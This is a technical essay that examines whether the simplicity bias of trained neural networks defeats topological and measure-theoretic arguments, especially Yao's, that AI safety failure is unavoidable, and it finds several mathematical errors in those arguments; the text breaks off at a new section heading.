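# Does the simplicity bias of trained networks defeat arguments that failure is unavoidable because most functions fail?

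## Functions a network can represent, typical functions and learned functions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers set the weights by training, which means running the network on examples, measuring its errors and changing the weights little by little to reduce the errors. Language models, image classifiers and most other current AI systems are networks of this kind. Given enough weights, a network can come close to almost any function, including functions that behave very badly, as most functions do in several precise senses.

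Some writers argue that AI systems must fail because almost all functions, networks or goals of some class fail. This is a genericity argument. But there is evidence that training does not pick from the class at random, and that trained networks compute functions far simpler than a typical one. Weighing the argument against this evidence requires distinguishing the functions a network can represent, the functions that are typical of that range, and the function that training produces.

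### Weights, functions and training

Consider a network with one layer of N hidden units. The input x is a list of numbers (the brightness of each pixel in an image, say). Each unit multiplies every number in the list by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation function. The output is a weighted sum of the units' results:

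φ(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N) + c

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Modern networks stack many such layers and add other components, but a network with fixed weights still computes one particular function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) named the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes the "parameter-function map". Different settings can give the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes the setting but not the function. So some functions may correspond to far more weight settings than others.

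Training starts from random weights. The programmer defines a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training examples, such as the sum of squared differences. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates each step from a small random batch of examples. Because the starting weights are random, two runs on the same data generally end at different functions. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, therefore treats the whole ensemble of possible networks as the proper object of study. Training yields a probability distribution over functions, so any claim about "the learned function" is a claim about which functions training is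 likely to produce.

### What universal approximation guarantees

Many genericity arguments rest on the universal approximation theorem. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a version for networks with a single hidden layer and an S-shaped "squashing" activation. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, a network with enough hidden units and suitable weights has an output φ(x) within ε of f(x) at every input x in the set. A family of networks with this property is called a universal approximator.

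A squashing unit with a very large input weight behaves like a step, with output close to 0 on one side of a threshold and close to 1 on the other. Subtracting a second step with a slightly higher threshold from the first produces a bump. Halverson notes that enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any curve.

Universal approximation depends very little on the details of the network. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, extended the theorem to any continuous, bounded and nonconstant activation, and attributed the result to the layered architecture rather than the choice of activation. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are also universal approximators, for functions from sequences to sequences. For a broad class of feedforward networks, *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) reduces the requirement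 to a single nonlinearity whose graph is not a straight line. Nearly every architecture is therefore universal, so an argument resting on universality alone would apply to nearly all of them equally.

Boolean functions on n inputs can be counted. Each function takes n yes/no answers and returns a yes or a no. There are 2^n possible combinations of answers, and a function assigns one of two outputs to each, so there are 2^(2^n) functions. For n = 2, there are four combinations and 16 functions, including "both", "either", "exactly one" and the function that always returns yes. For n = 3, there are 256 functions. For n = 7, there are 128 combinations and 2^128 functions, about 3.4 × 10^38.

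A modest network can represent essentially all of the 2^128 Boolean functions of seven inputs. Hornik and colleagues showed that k hidden units are enough to match any function exactly on k points, so 128 units are enough for any of these functions, since seven binary inputs have 128 combinations. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each, and checked that it could express almost all of the functions.

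The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist. It does not specify how many units a given accuracy requires, as those who proved it in 1989 pointed out, or guarantee that gradient descent will find those weights. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) adds that a network that fits a finite set of examples may still do badly on new ones.

Ordinary training can fail to find a function that a network is able to represent. Parity functions are an example. A parity function takes some subset of its inputs and outputs whether the number of yeses among them is odd or even. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) took a network wide enough to represent every parity on d inputs and trained it on a parity picked at random. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around d = 30 training made no progress beyond chance in reasonable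 time. They explained this by proving that the variation in the gradient across the 2^d parities shrinks in proportion to 1/2^d, so a training step carries almost no information about which parity produced the data. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD can still learn parities in polynomial time, given small enough batches and a carefully constructed starting point. In a related result, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a function only if a shallow network can approximate it at least weakly.

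People usually cite this gap as bad news because training may miss good weights even if they exist. But training may also miss bad weights, so the fact that a network could compute a disastrous function does not show that it will learn one.

### Four claims about failure

Arguments about unavoidable failure slide easily between four claims:

- Some function in the class fails.
- Almost every function in the class fails.
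- Every function in the class fails.
- The function that training yields will probably fail.

Mathematicians call a property generic when it holds for almost every member of a space. "Almost every" can be defined by counting, by measure (the exceptions have probability zero, or close to it) or topologically (the exceptions form a set that is negligible in a sense that involves closeness rather than probability). Counting is enough for Boolean functions.

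Suppose the correct answer to a problem with seven yes/no inputs is the value of the first input. A learner sees the correct answers for 64 of the 128 rows of the truth table, chosen at random. There are 2^64 functions, about 1.8 × 10^19, that fit this data, and exactly one of them is right on all the remaining rows. Almost every function that fits the data therefore fails on at least one unseen row, and a typical one gets about half of the unseen rows wrong.

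One learner picks uniformly at random from the functions that fit the training rows. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) included such a learner in their experiments on this class of functions in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, and it did no better than guessing on the unseen rows. A second learner picks, from the functions that fit, one that depends on the fewest inputs. Its only possible mistakes are the two constant functions and the twelve functions that copy or reverse one of the other six inputs. Each of these fourteen agrees with the correct answer on exactly 64 rows, so it fits the training rows only if they are precisely those 64. The chance that any of the fourteen fits is below one in 10^36, so the second learner returns the correct function practically every time.

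Both learners have the same data and the same class of functions, almost all of which fail, but only one learner fails. The proportion of functions that fail therefore can't explain the difference. So we can't infer that the trained function will probably fail from the fact that some functions fail, or even that almost all do. If every function failed, the trained function would fail too, whichever one training selected, but this class contains the correct function.

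The training data alone cannot determine which function the network learns either, since all 2^64 functions fit them perfectly. In real networks, too, many weight settings can reach the same low loss, and some of them behave quite differently away from the training examples. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as underspecification.

The leading candidate is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to compute functions that are simple by a stated measure. Researchers use the term in two ways. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) applies it to a preference for simple functions "even before training", when the weights are still random. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply it to what training finds. Evidence for the bias in one sense may not be evidence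 for it in the other, because training could undo an initial bias. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) says recent work has repeatedly found a distribution over functions skewed sharply toward simple ones.

A claim about simplicity bias also needs to state its measure of simplicity, because a different function may count as the simple one under a different measure. The learner above counted inputs. Theorists often prefer Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in a chosen programming language. No algorithm can compute that in general, so experimenters use substitutes such as the compressed size of the function's table of outputs. What "simple" should mean for a neural network is still unsettled, and *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) treats the lack of a usable definition as a basic obstacle.

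### Kinds of failure

"Fails" is as ambiguous as "almost every". In a slight variation on the example, the correct answer is the first input except in one special row, where it is the reverse. Half the time, the special row will be missing from the training data. The learner that prefers few inputs will then return "the first input", which is right on 127 rows and wrong on one. Whether that counts as failure depends on the standard.

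The universal approximation theorem, as stated above, requires the approximation to be close at every input. By this standard, the strictest, a network fails if it is far off at even one. Average accuracy is a much weaker requirement, and trained networks can meet it while missing the stricter one by a wide margin. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve. Its average error was 0.0028, but its error at the worst point was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large.

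More often, people care whether a system is wrong on a sizeable share of inputs, as when a classifier mislabels many new photographs. A typical Boolean function of seven inputs fails by this standard as well as by the stricter one that counts any error as failure. Whatever the correct function is, all but one of the 2^128 functions are wrong on at least one row of the truth table, and fewer than one in a hundred million are wrong on a quarter of the rows or less. The choice of standard matters a great deal for a trained network, because it may make some errors but very few.

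A network that is highly accurate on a test set may still make errors that an opponent can easily find. An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, constructed classification problems on which a network of fixed size can get every training and validation example right. Yet with enough data, arbitrarily small changes to at most two coordinates of the input will flip its answer on some of those examples. Networks that are both stable and accurate exist for these problems, but their size has to vary with the data.

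Catastrophic errors differ from all of these because they are defined by their consequences, not their frequency. If the special row in the example launches a missile, an error there could be catastrophic even though the error rate is only one in 128. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers test language models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If a behaviour occurs independently once in a million queries, a test of a thousand queries has about a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it, while a billion queries would produce it about a thousand times. For high-stakes risks, Jones, Tong and colleagues write, "even a single failure can be catastrophic". Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, uses the word differently, for points where a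 tiny change of input sharply changes a system's behaviour, whether or not anyone is harmed.

These standards differ enough that an argument can establish failure by one without settling whether a network fails by the others. Evidence about the average accuracy of trained networks bears directly on the share of inputs they get wrong, but much less directly on adversarial weakness or a single disastrous mistake.

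### The transfer step

Genericity arguments typically go from mathematics about what networks can represent, or about what most functions do, to a conclusion about the systems people build. This inference is the transfer step. Yao, for instance, goes from a theorem about almost all sufficiently complex networks to a conclusion about every useful network.

A proof that every function in the class fails would show that trained networks fail, because it would not matter which function training selected. A premise about training could also support that conclusion, for example that training selects functions of each kind roughly in proportion to their number, or that it is biased toward functions that fail. An argument with neither is incomplete, even if its mathematics is sound. The remaining questions are which genericity arguments depend on the transfer step from most functions to learned functions,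 and whether the simplicity bias of real networks is strong enough, and of the right sort, to block that step for each kind of failure.

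## Arguments from topology and measure that failure is unavoidable

Yao argues in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* that every useful network must fail at inputs spread densely through its input space, using singularity theory, the study of points where smooth maps flatten or fold. Earlier the same year, *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) used measure theory to argue that the safe settings of a network's weights have zero volume, so training will never find them. Both arguments start from established theorems, and their problems are mostly in what Yao infers from those theorems.

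### From generic functions to useful networks

The argument from singularities has four steps:

1. Almost every smooth function has a dense set of singularities, where a small change of input can produce a large change of behaviour. Yao attributes this to a theorem of the American mathematician Hassler Whitney.
2. As networks grow, the functions they can compute become dense in the space of smooth functions. That is, every smooth function has some network as close to it as desired.
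3. A randomly chosen network, if it is large enough, therefore almost surely fails nearly everywhere. For any ε > 0, there is a size beyond which the probability of a "catastrophe density" below 1 − ε is itself less than ε.
4. Real tasks require functions of this unstable kind, so any network that is useful on them must fail densely too.

Yao's main evidence for the claim about real tasks is that adversarial examples exist. Yao also uses measurements of how unevenly networks respond to changes in their weights.

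The argument uses "dense" in two senses. A set of points is dense if every ball, however small, contains one of them, whereas a catastrophe density of 1 − ε means that catastrophic inputs make up that share of the input space. The fractions are dense on the number line, since there is one in every interval, but their total length is zero. So even if the singularities were dense in the first sense, that would not show that most inputs fail.

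Yao anticipates the objection that networks work well in practice, and replies that their failures are latent. Test data lie in a thin, low-dimensional part of the input space, so they rarely trigger a failure. Many tasks also tolerate some errors. Finally, training is "biased towards finding locally stable regions" of weight space that do well on the training data. This masks failures on that data but leaves them elsewhere, where adversaries and unfamiliar inputs can expose them.

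This reply is coherent up to a point, since a set can fill nearly all of a space and still miss a thin sheet inside it. But it gives up the random draw that the theorem about large networks depends on, because training that favours stable regions does not pick networks at random. Yao also moves from saying that training does not guarantee stability away from the training data to saying that mathematics guarantees instability there. The second claim is much stronger and has to come from the theorem about generic functions.

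### What Whitney and Morse proved

Whitney (1955), in *On singularities of mappings of Euclidean spaces*, studied smooth maps from the plane to the plane, which take a pair of numbers (x, y) to another pair (u, v). Near most points, such a map stretches and turns a tiny disc but keeps it two-dimensional. At a singular point it flattens the disc, to a first approximation, onto a line or a point. A point is singular when the Jacobian determinant, J = (∂u/∂x)(∂v/∂y) − (∂u/∂y)(∂v/∂x), equals zero there.

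Whitney proved that any smooth map from the plane to itself has maps arbitrarily close to it whose singular points are all folds or cusps. In suitable coordinates, a fold has the form u = x², v = y, which doubles the plane over along the line x = 0, like a sheet of paper. A cusp has the form u = xy − x³, v = y. The singular points form smooth curves, and the cusps are isolated points on them, as *Old and new results on density of stable mappings* (Ruas, 2022) explains in detail.

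These singularities lie on a curve, which has no area, and any disc placed away from the curve contains none of them, so they are not dense. For a smooth map, J varies continuously, so if it were zero on a dense set of points, it would be zero everywhere, and the map would send the whole plane to a set with no area. Whitney's theorem implies that an arbitrarily small adjustment turns even that map into one with only folds and cusps.

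For functions with a single output, Whitney cites Marston Morse's earlier result that an arbitrarily small adjustment to a smooth function can make all its critical points isolated. A critical point is one where the slope is zero in every direction, such as a peak, a pit or a mountain pass. More generally, transversality theory shows that the singular points of a typical smooth map with n inputs and p outputs, where p is no larger than n, form a set of dimension at most p − 1. These are isolated points when p = 1 and curves in Whitney's case, where p = 2. A smooth image classifier with 150,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs would typically have a singular set of dimension at most 999 in a space of dimension 150,000.

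Density plays a large part in singularity theory, where it is a property of sets of maps. A map is stable if every sufficiently close map looks the same after a smooth change of coordinates. Whitney showed that stable maps of the plane are dense among all smooth maps of the plane, so every smooth map has stable maps arbitrarily close to it. As Ruas recounts, René Thom showed in 1959 that stable maps are not dense among smooth maps between nine-dimensional spaces, and John Mather later worked out exactly which dimensions make them dense. Mather also proved that a weaker, topological kind of stability is generic in all dimensions.

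Another problem with treating these singularities as failures is that the output at a fold is unusually insensitive to the input. Moving x from 0 to 0.01 changes u = x² by only 0.0001. The sensitivity appears when solving for x given u. Near u = 0, a tiny change in u produces a much larger change in x, and once u drops below zero, no real x solves the equation. Thom's catastrophe theory uses folds in this backward direction to model systems whose state must jump when the solution it was following disappears. A feedforward network computes outputs from inputs, so a fold in its function does not cause a jump.

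Results about random networks are more modest than Yao's premise. *Critical Points of Random Neural Networks* (Di Lillo, 2025) calculates the expected number of critical points in infinitely wide networks with random weights. Under certain smoothness conditions, this number levels off, grows polynomially or grows exponentially with depth, depending on the activation function. When those conditions fail, the count in simulations rises as the resolution gets finer, which may mean that the true number is infinite. This is probably the closest mathematical result to networks crowded with singularities. However, it applies to networks before training, and a critical point is only a place where the output's slope is zero.

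### Continuous functions with trouble everywhere

There is a theorem of the kind Yao needs for functions that are continuous but not necessarily smooth. Stefan Banach and Stefan Mazurkiewicz showed in 1931 that a typical continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has no finite derivative at any point, not even from one side. *Differentiability versus continuity* (2018) explains that "typical" is meant topologically, so the exceptions form a meagre set, which is a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

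Such results can depend on fine details of the definition. Functions with no derivative anywhere are typical if only finite slopes count as derivatives, but exceptional if infinite slopes count too. An addendum to *Some peculiarities of order 2 bases of N and the Erdos-Turan conjecture* (2015) recalls Stanisław Saks's proof that the functions with no one-sided derivative anywhere, finite or infinite, are meagre.

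The Banach–Mazurkiewicz theorem states that almost every continuous function is nowhere differentiable. This does not help Yao's argument, because ordinary networks never compute such functions. A network with smooth activations has a derivative everywhere, and a ReLU network has one everywhere except at the kinks where its flat pieces join. This holds even though, by the universal approximation theorem, these networks can come arbitrarily close to every continuous function.

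A dense family therefore need not share the generic properties of the space around it. Fractions, for example, are dense among the real numbers, but no fraction is irrational, even though almost all real numbers are. A network can approximate a jagged function's values to within 0.001 without matching its slopes, and can be perfectly smooth. So Yao's inference from "networks can approximate almost any function" to "almost all large networks behave like almost all functions" fails, whatever is true of generic functions.

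### What "measure 1" could mean

Yao also states that the functions with dense singularities have "measure 1" among all smooth functions. Whitney's theorem is topological, however, and topological genericity does not imply high probability, even on the number line. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke give an example in *Prevalence* using the Liouville numbers, which are irrational numbers that fractions approximate extraordinarily well. The Liouville numbers are topologically generic, but a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being a Liouville number.

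Function spaces pose a further difficulty because they have no natural notion of volume. Ordinary volume stays the same when a shape moves. Suppose a volume on a function space had this property, and some ball of radius r had finite volume. Hunt and colleagues point out that in infinitely many dimensions, this ball contains infinitely many separate balls of radius r/4. These all have equal volume and their total is finite, so each must have volume zero. But in the usual (separable) function spaces, countably many balls of this size cover the whole space, so it would have volume zero too. The only alternative is for every ball to have infinite volume.

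The usual substitute is prevalence, which Hunt, Sauer and Yorke developed. A set of functions is "shy" if there is a random perturbation that, when added to any function, gives a function in the set with probability zero. A property is prevalent if the functions that lack it form a shy set. For example, almost every function on [0, 1] has a nonzero average, because if we add a random constant to any function, exactly one value of the constant makes the average zero. In machine learning, *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) uses prevalence to define "almost every".

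Yao's premise can be tested using prevalence, the standard replacement for "measure 1", at least for functions of one variable. Hunt and colleagues prove that almost every twice continuously differentiable function has no point where its first and second derivatives are both zero, so its critical points are isolated. They confirm in the same paper that almost every continuous function is nowhere differentiable. Almost all smooth functions therefore behave as Morse's theorem suggests, and the jagged functions are ones that networks do not compute.

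Yao's proof sketch gets a probability in another way, from the distribution over functions that random weights induce. Yao says that as networks grow, this distribution converges to one on the space of all smooth functions. Limits of this kind exist in some settings. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) studies how fast random networks approach a Gaussian limit as they get wider, but notes that the case where depth grows along with width remains largely open.

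Even where there is a limit, knowing what almost every function does would not tell us what a random draw from that limit does. Galeati and Gubinelli (2020), in *Prevalence of ρ-irregularity and related properties*, observe that draws from any single probability distribution on a standard function space lie in a shy set with probability one. Claims about "almost every function" and "almost every random draw" therefore need separate proofs.

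A property that holds with probability 1 in the limit need not hold for the finite networks, either. Suppose we pick one of the fractions 1/n, 2/n, …, n/n at random. As n grows, the distribution of the pick approaches the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A number drawn from that uniform distribution is irrational with probability 1, but our pick is rational for every n.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

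Yao has a separate argument for ReLU networks that avoids infinite-dimensional spaces altogether. Each ReLU unit switches on along a flat boundary in the input space, where its graph has a kink. Yao calls these boundaries catastrophic and estimates the share of inputs that lie within a distance δ of one. For 100 units, two inputs, δ = 0.01 and an input region of radius 1, the estimate is about 43 per cent, and Yao concludes that over 40 per cent of the input space is "catastrophically unstable". (The worked example reverses the exponents in the theorem it is meant to illustrate, which makes one of the two terms a hundred times smaller.)

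At a kink, the slope of a ReLU network changes but its output remains continuous. For example, a ReLU unit outputs 0 when its total input is −0.01 and 0.01 when its total input is 0.01. If the network's steepest slope is L, moving the input by δ changes the output by at most L × δ, however many kinks lie in between. A large L may make the network unstable, but then it is also unstable in the middle of the steep linear pieces, away from any kink.

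Yao's bound also doesn't depend on the weights, only on the number of units, the number of inputs, δ and the size of the region. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, setting every output weight to zero produces a constant function, which is perfectly stable. Under the bound, 43 per cent of that function's inputs still count as catastrophic. Large constants inside the units could also move all 100 boundaries outside the region, so that the function has no kinks within it.

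For large networks, Yao gives a different formula: the catastrophe density is at least 1 − exp(−αC/δ^(d−1)), where C is the network's size, d is the number of inputs and α is about 0.347 when d = 2. If δ = 0.001 and the density may be at most 1 per cent, the maximum safe size is about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. Yao concludes from this that no non-trivial network can be safe. GPT-4, assumed to have 10¹² parameters, exceeds the limit by a factor of about 10¹⁷.

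A network with a single unit also exceeds it, by a factor of about 35,000. It computes a function that is flat on one side of a line and a ramp on the other. The formula gives this network a catastrophe density within 10⁻¹⁵⁰ of 100 per cent. The geometry gives a far smaller figure, because the inputs within 0.001 of a line through the centre of a disc of radius 1 form a strip with an area of about 0.004, which is 0.13 per cent of the disc.

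The error seems to lie in the role of δ. The density should fall as δ shrinks, because fewer points lie within a smaller distance of a kink. It does fall in the estimate for 100 units, but in the formula for large networks it rises towards 100 per cent as δ approaches zero, so the two results cannot both describe nearness to a kink. Yao claims that the smallest useful network is larger than the largest safe one, but takes the upper limit on safe size from the faulty formula. Yao also cites the enormous number of flat pieces that a ReLU network can have, but the number of pieces does not show how steep they are.

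### Safe weights with zero volume

*The Alignment Trap* considers weights instead of functions. A network with n weights corresponds to a point in n-dimensional space, where ordinary volume (Lebesgue measure) is well defined, which avoids the difficulties with function spaces. Yao claims that the weights of robustly safe ReLU networks have measure zero. The paper's other arguments include a count of safe Boolean functions and a proof that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the coNP-completeness result but cautions that such results concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify. Even when verification is hard, a network may be safe without anyone being able to prove it.

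Yao's proof about volume is by contradiction. Yao defines a network's safety margin M(w) as the smallest distance from any input to the network's decision boundary, and counts the network as safe if M(w) is at least ε. Yao then supposes that the safe settings have positive volume. By a theorem of Lebesgue, one of them, w₀, would be a density point, meaning that the safe share of a ball around w₀ approaches 100 per cent as the ball shrinks. But Yao argues that a step in the direction that reduces M makes the network unsafe, so every ball around w₀ contains unsafe settings, which is supposed to contradict w₀ being a density point.

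Suppose that ε is 0.1 and the margin at w₀ is 0.15. Because M is a continuous function of the weights, as Yao notes, every setting in some ball around w₀ has a margin above 0.1. Every network in that ball is therefore safe, and the ball has positive volume. In general, the settings that satisfy a strict inequality on a continuous quantity form an open set, and every nonempty open set has positive volume.

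The contradiction fails even without a strict margin, because a density point requires only that the safe share approach 100 per cent as the neighbourhood around it shrinks. For example, the irrational numbers make up the full length of every interval on the number line, even though every interval also contains fractions.

A small network shows how easily a safe region can arise. It has ten ReLU units and two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and an output above 1 counts as catastrophic. If all 41 weights and constants lie between −0.1 and 0.1, no unit can exceed 0.3 and the output cannot exceed 0.4, so every setting in this 41-dimensional box is safe. The box is tiny compared with the range of weights one might consider, and its networks are not very useful, but its volume is not zero. For the same reason, a useful network that meets its safety limits by some margin has a safe neighbourhood.

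Yao's own experiment also found safe policies. Of 50,000 linear policies sampled at random, 186 (0.372 per cent) had an estimated hazard rate below the chosen safety threshold of 1 per cent. If safe policies in this class had measure zero, the sample would almost surely have contained none. At this rate, finding a safe policy by random sampling would take about 270 attempts on average. For a network with a million weights, Yao estimates that it would take on the order of 2^1,000,000 attempts. Safe settings may well become much rarer as networks grow, but the experiment did not test this, and even very rare settings can have positive measure.

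### Training paths that miss their target

*The Alignment Trap* also argues that training will never arrive at a safe network. If right, this claim would supply the transfer step, because it is about training itself. It rests on transversality theory, which describes how curves and surfaces typically meet. Two random lines in a plane usually cross, but in three-dimensional space they usually miss each other. More generally, a typical curve misses any smooth surface whose dimension is at least two less than that of the space around it. Yao reasons that a training run traces a path through weight space, so it will miss a sufficiently thin safe set.

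A training path can hit a set with zero volume, just as a path across a plane can easily cross a line, which has zero area. Yao therefore assumes as an axiom that the safe set has dimension less than n − 1. Yao also assumes as an axiom that a training path starting outside the safe set almost surely never enters it, which leaves very little for the theorem to prove.

Yao appeals to transversality theorems to justify the axiom. In the version that Hunt and colleagues state, almost every curve in a family indexed by adjustable parameters misses a thin target, provided that the family as a whole meets the target transversally. This roughly means that changing the parameters can push the curves past the target in every direction. Gradient descent need not satisfy this condition, because minimizing the loss can bring all of its paths to the same place.

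The simplest example is the loss x² + y², with two weights. Its only minimum is the origin, a single point in a plane, which has a low enough dimension to satisfy Yao's axiom on dimension. The gradient at (x, y) is (2x, 2y), so gradient descent with a step size of ½ lands exactly on the origin in one step from every starting point. Gradient flow, the idealisation with infinitely small steps, follows the path (x₀e^(−2t), y₀e^(−2t)). Unless it starts at the origin, it never reaches the origin in finite time, so strictly speaking it avoids it. But every path converges to the origin, and by t = 10 the remaining distance is about two billionths of the starting distance.

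Training can get close enough to a thin set for practical purposes, or networks could not learn their training data. Fitting k numerical targets exactly imposes k equations on the weights, so the solutions typically form a set with k fewer dimensions than the whole space. With a thousand targets, this set is far thinner than Yao's argument requires, yet training regularly gets extremely close to such sets because the loss measures the distance from the targets.

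Avoidance is much more plausible when the loss is unrelated to safety, because reducing the loss then gives training no particular tendency to pass through the thin safe set. Yao goes further and claims that training works against safety, because the directions in weight space that improve capability and safety are "generally anti-aligned". Yao argues that capability comes from broad statistical patterns, while safety consists of sharp, arbitrary exceptions that training tends to smooth away.

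This is the sort of premise that the transfer step needs, but Yao only sketches it and does not measure how often the two directions conflict or by how much. The sketch also assumes that training is more likely to produce smooth functions than irregular ones. That is a form of simplicity bias, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that trained networks resemble random ones.

### When safety is an exact equation

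The claim of measure zero does hold for some definitions of safety. Suppose a network is safe only if its output at a certain input is exactly 0.5. Any change to the constant added at the end of the network breaks this condition, so the safe settings form an infinitely thin sheet in weight space. The same is true of most conditions that require a continuous quantity to take one exact value. But if any output between 0.499 and 0.501 is acceptable, the sheet becomes a slab with positive volume.

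Yao claims that such tolerances make no difference, and offers a theorem that impossibility results for perfect safety carry over to every positive error tolerance. The proof starts from a small tolerance δ at which the safe set supposedly has measure zero. It extends this to a larger tolerance ε by stating that the networks safe within ε are a subset of those safe within δ. This inclusion is backwards, because a looser tolerance admits more networks, as the slab shows. The smaller set having measure zero therefore does not imply that the larger one does.

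The claim about volume also supports a PAC-Bayes theorem about learning. PAC-Bayes theory describes a learner by two probability distributions over networks, a prior P fixed before the learner sees any data and a posterior Q that takes the data into account. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q is from P, and it is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a set that has probability zero under P. Yao assumes that the safe set S has probability zero under P and that every network outside S has a risk of at least some fixed ε_min > 0. A learner with finite data can reach only a finite divergence, so Q must also give S probability zero, and the expected risk is then at least ε_min.

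The deduction is valid, but its assumptions are almost impossible to satisfy together. Elsewhere in the paper, Yao takes the measure of unsafety to be a continuous function of the weights. If the risk is continuous, zero on S and at least ε_min everywhere else, then S is exactly the set of weight settings with risk strictly below ε_min. S is therefore open, and any prior that spreads its probability over all of weight space gives S positive probability unless S is empty. If safety is defined by an exact equation, S does have probability zero, but networks just outside S then have risks arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no ε_min. The theorem therefore does not rule out learners finding networks with extremely small risk, which is all that most safety standards require.

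### A version without these errors

A better argument would drop the claims about dense singularities and measure zero and rely only on safe networks being rare. It would require a probability distribution μ over weight settings, such as the distribution of starting weights, and a definite standard of safety. Let η be the probability that a network drawn from μ meets the standard. For networks of realistic size, η could be extremely small, which is consistent with both Whitney's theorem and the openness of the safe set.

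Yao's point about latent failures can strengthen this argument. We can restrict the argument to networks that perform well on the training distribution, and let η be the share of these that also behave safely elsewhere. Good performance in ordinary use is then no objection, because all of these networks perform well there. The claim is that most of them fail on inputs that training did not cover. This is certainly true for lookup tables and Boolean functions, as the truth table with 64 unseen rows illustrated.

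But training replaces μ with another distribution, Q. Suppose training makes no set of networks more than K times as likely as it was under μ. Then the probability that a trained network is safe is at most K × η. In Yao's sample of linear policies, η was 0.372 per cent. If K were 10, at most 3.72 per cent of trained policies would meet the threshold, and the argument would succeed. If K were 270 or more, the bound would exceed 100 per cent, and we could conclude nothing from it.

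For the learner in the truth-table example that preferred functions of few inputs, K is about 2⁶⁴, which cancels the one-in-2⁶⁴ rarity of the correct function. For gradient descent on x² + y², no finite K exists, because every starting point leads to the same place. The transfer step in this version is the claim that K is small compared with 1/η. Establishing it would require evidence about which functions networks tend to compute at random initialisation and how much training changes that tendency.

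## How much of function space a finite network reaches

A network computes an atypical function even before training, whatever its starting weights. Most continuous functions can't be computed by any finite network, and most Boolean functions of a few dozen inputs can't be computed by a network with a trillion weights. ReLU networks also tend to compute functions that are much less complex than their size allows. A statement can therefore be true of almost all functions without being true of any function that a finite network computes.

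### Dense but negligible

Consider the continuous functions on a cube of inputs, and let the distance between two functions be the largest gap between their outputs at any input. By the universal approximation theorem, the functions that finite networks compute are dense in this space. They are also meagre, which takes three steps to prove:

1. Fix an architecture and allow only weights between −C and C. These settings form a closed and bounded set in a finite-dimensional space, so the set is compact: every infinite sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set. If the activation is continuous, the function varies continuously with the weights, so the resulting functions also form a compact set, as Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018), in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*, prove.
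2. A compact set of continuous functions cannot contain a ball. Take any function f and any radius r, and choose infinitely many separate patches of the cube. Adding a bump of height r/2 to f on one patch at a time gives infinitely many functions within r of f. Any two of them are r/2 apart, so no subsequence converges. Compact sets are also closed, and a closed set that contains no ball is nowhere dense.
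3. There are only countably many architectures, since each is a finite list of layer sizes. For each one, the bounds C = 1, 2, 3, … eventually cover every weight setting. So the functions of all finite networks form a countable union of nowhere dense sets, which is therefore meagre.

The proof requires only that there are countably many architectures and that the function a network computes depends continuously on its weights, so it covers transformers too. If the activation is smooth, the proof also works in the space of smooth functions, where Yao makes the topological argument that failure is unavoidable.

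Finite networks compute only a meagre set of functions, so the property of not being computed by any finite network is topologically generic. A generic property can therefore fail for every finite network, so topological genericity alone cannot show that a network has or lacks a flaw.

Density requires networks of unlimited size. Petersen and colleagues show that for any fixed architecture with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations, there is a continuous function and a tolerance such that no setting of the weights brings the network within that tolerance of the function.

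A network can also approach some functions only if its weights grow without limit. For example, tanh(hx)/h approaches x as h shrinks. With h = 0.01, the error on the interval from −1 to 1 is about 0.00003 and the output weight is 100. As the error shrinks to zero, the output weight grows towards infinity, and no tanh network computes x exactly. Petersen and colleagues prove that such functions exist for nearly all common activations except ReLU, and suggest this as one reason why weights sometimes explode during training.

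### Bits and Boolean functions

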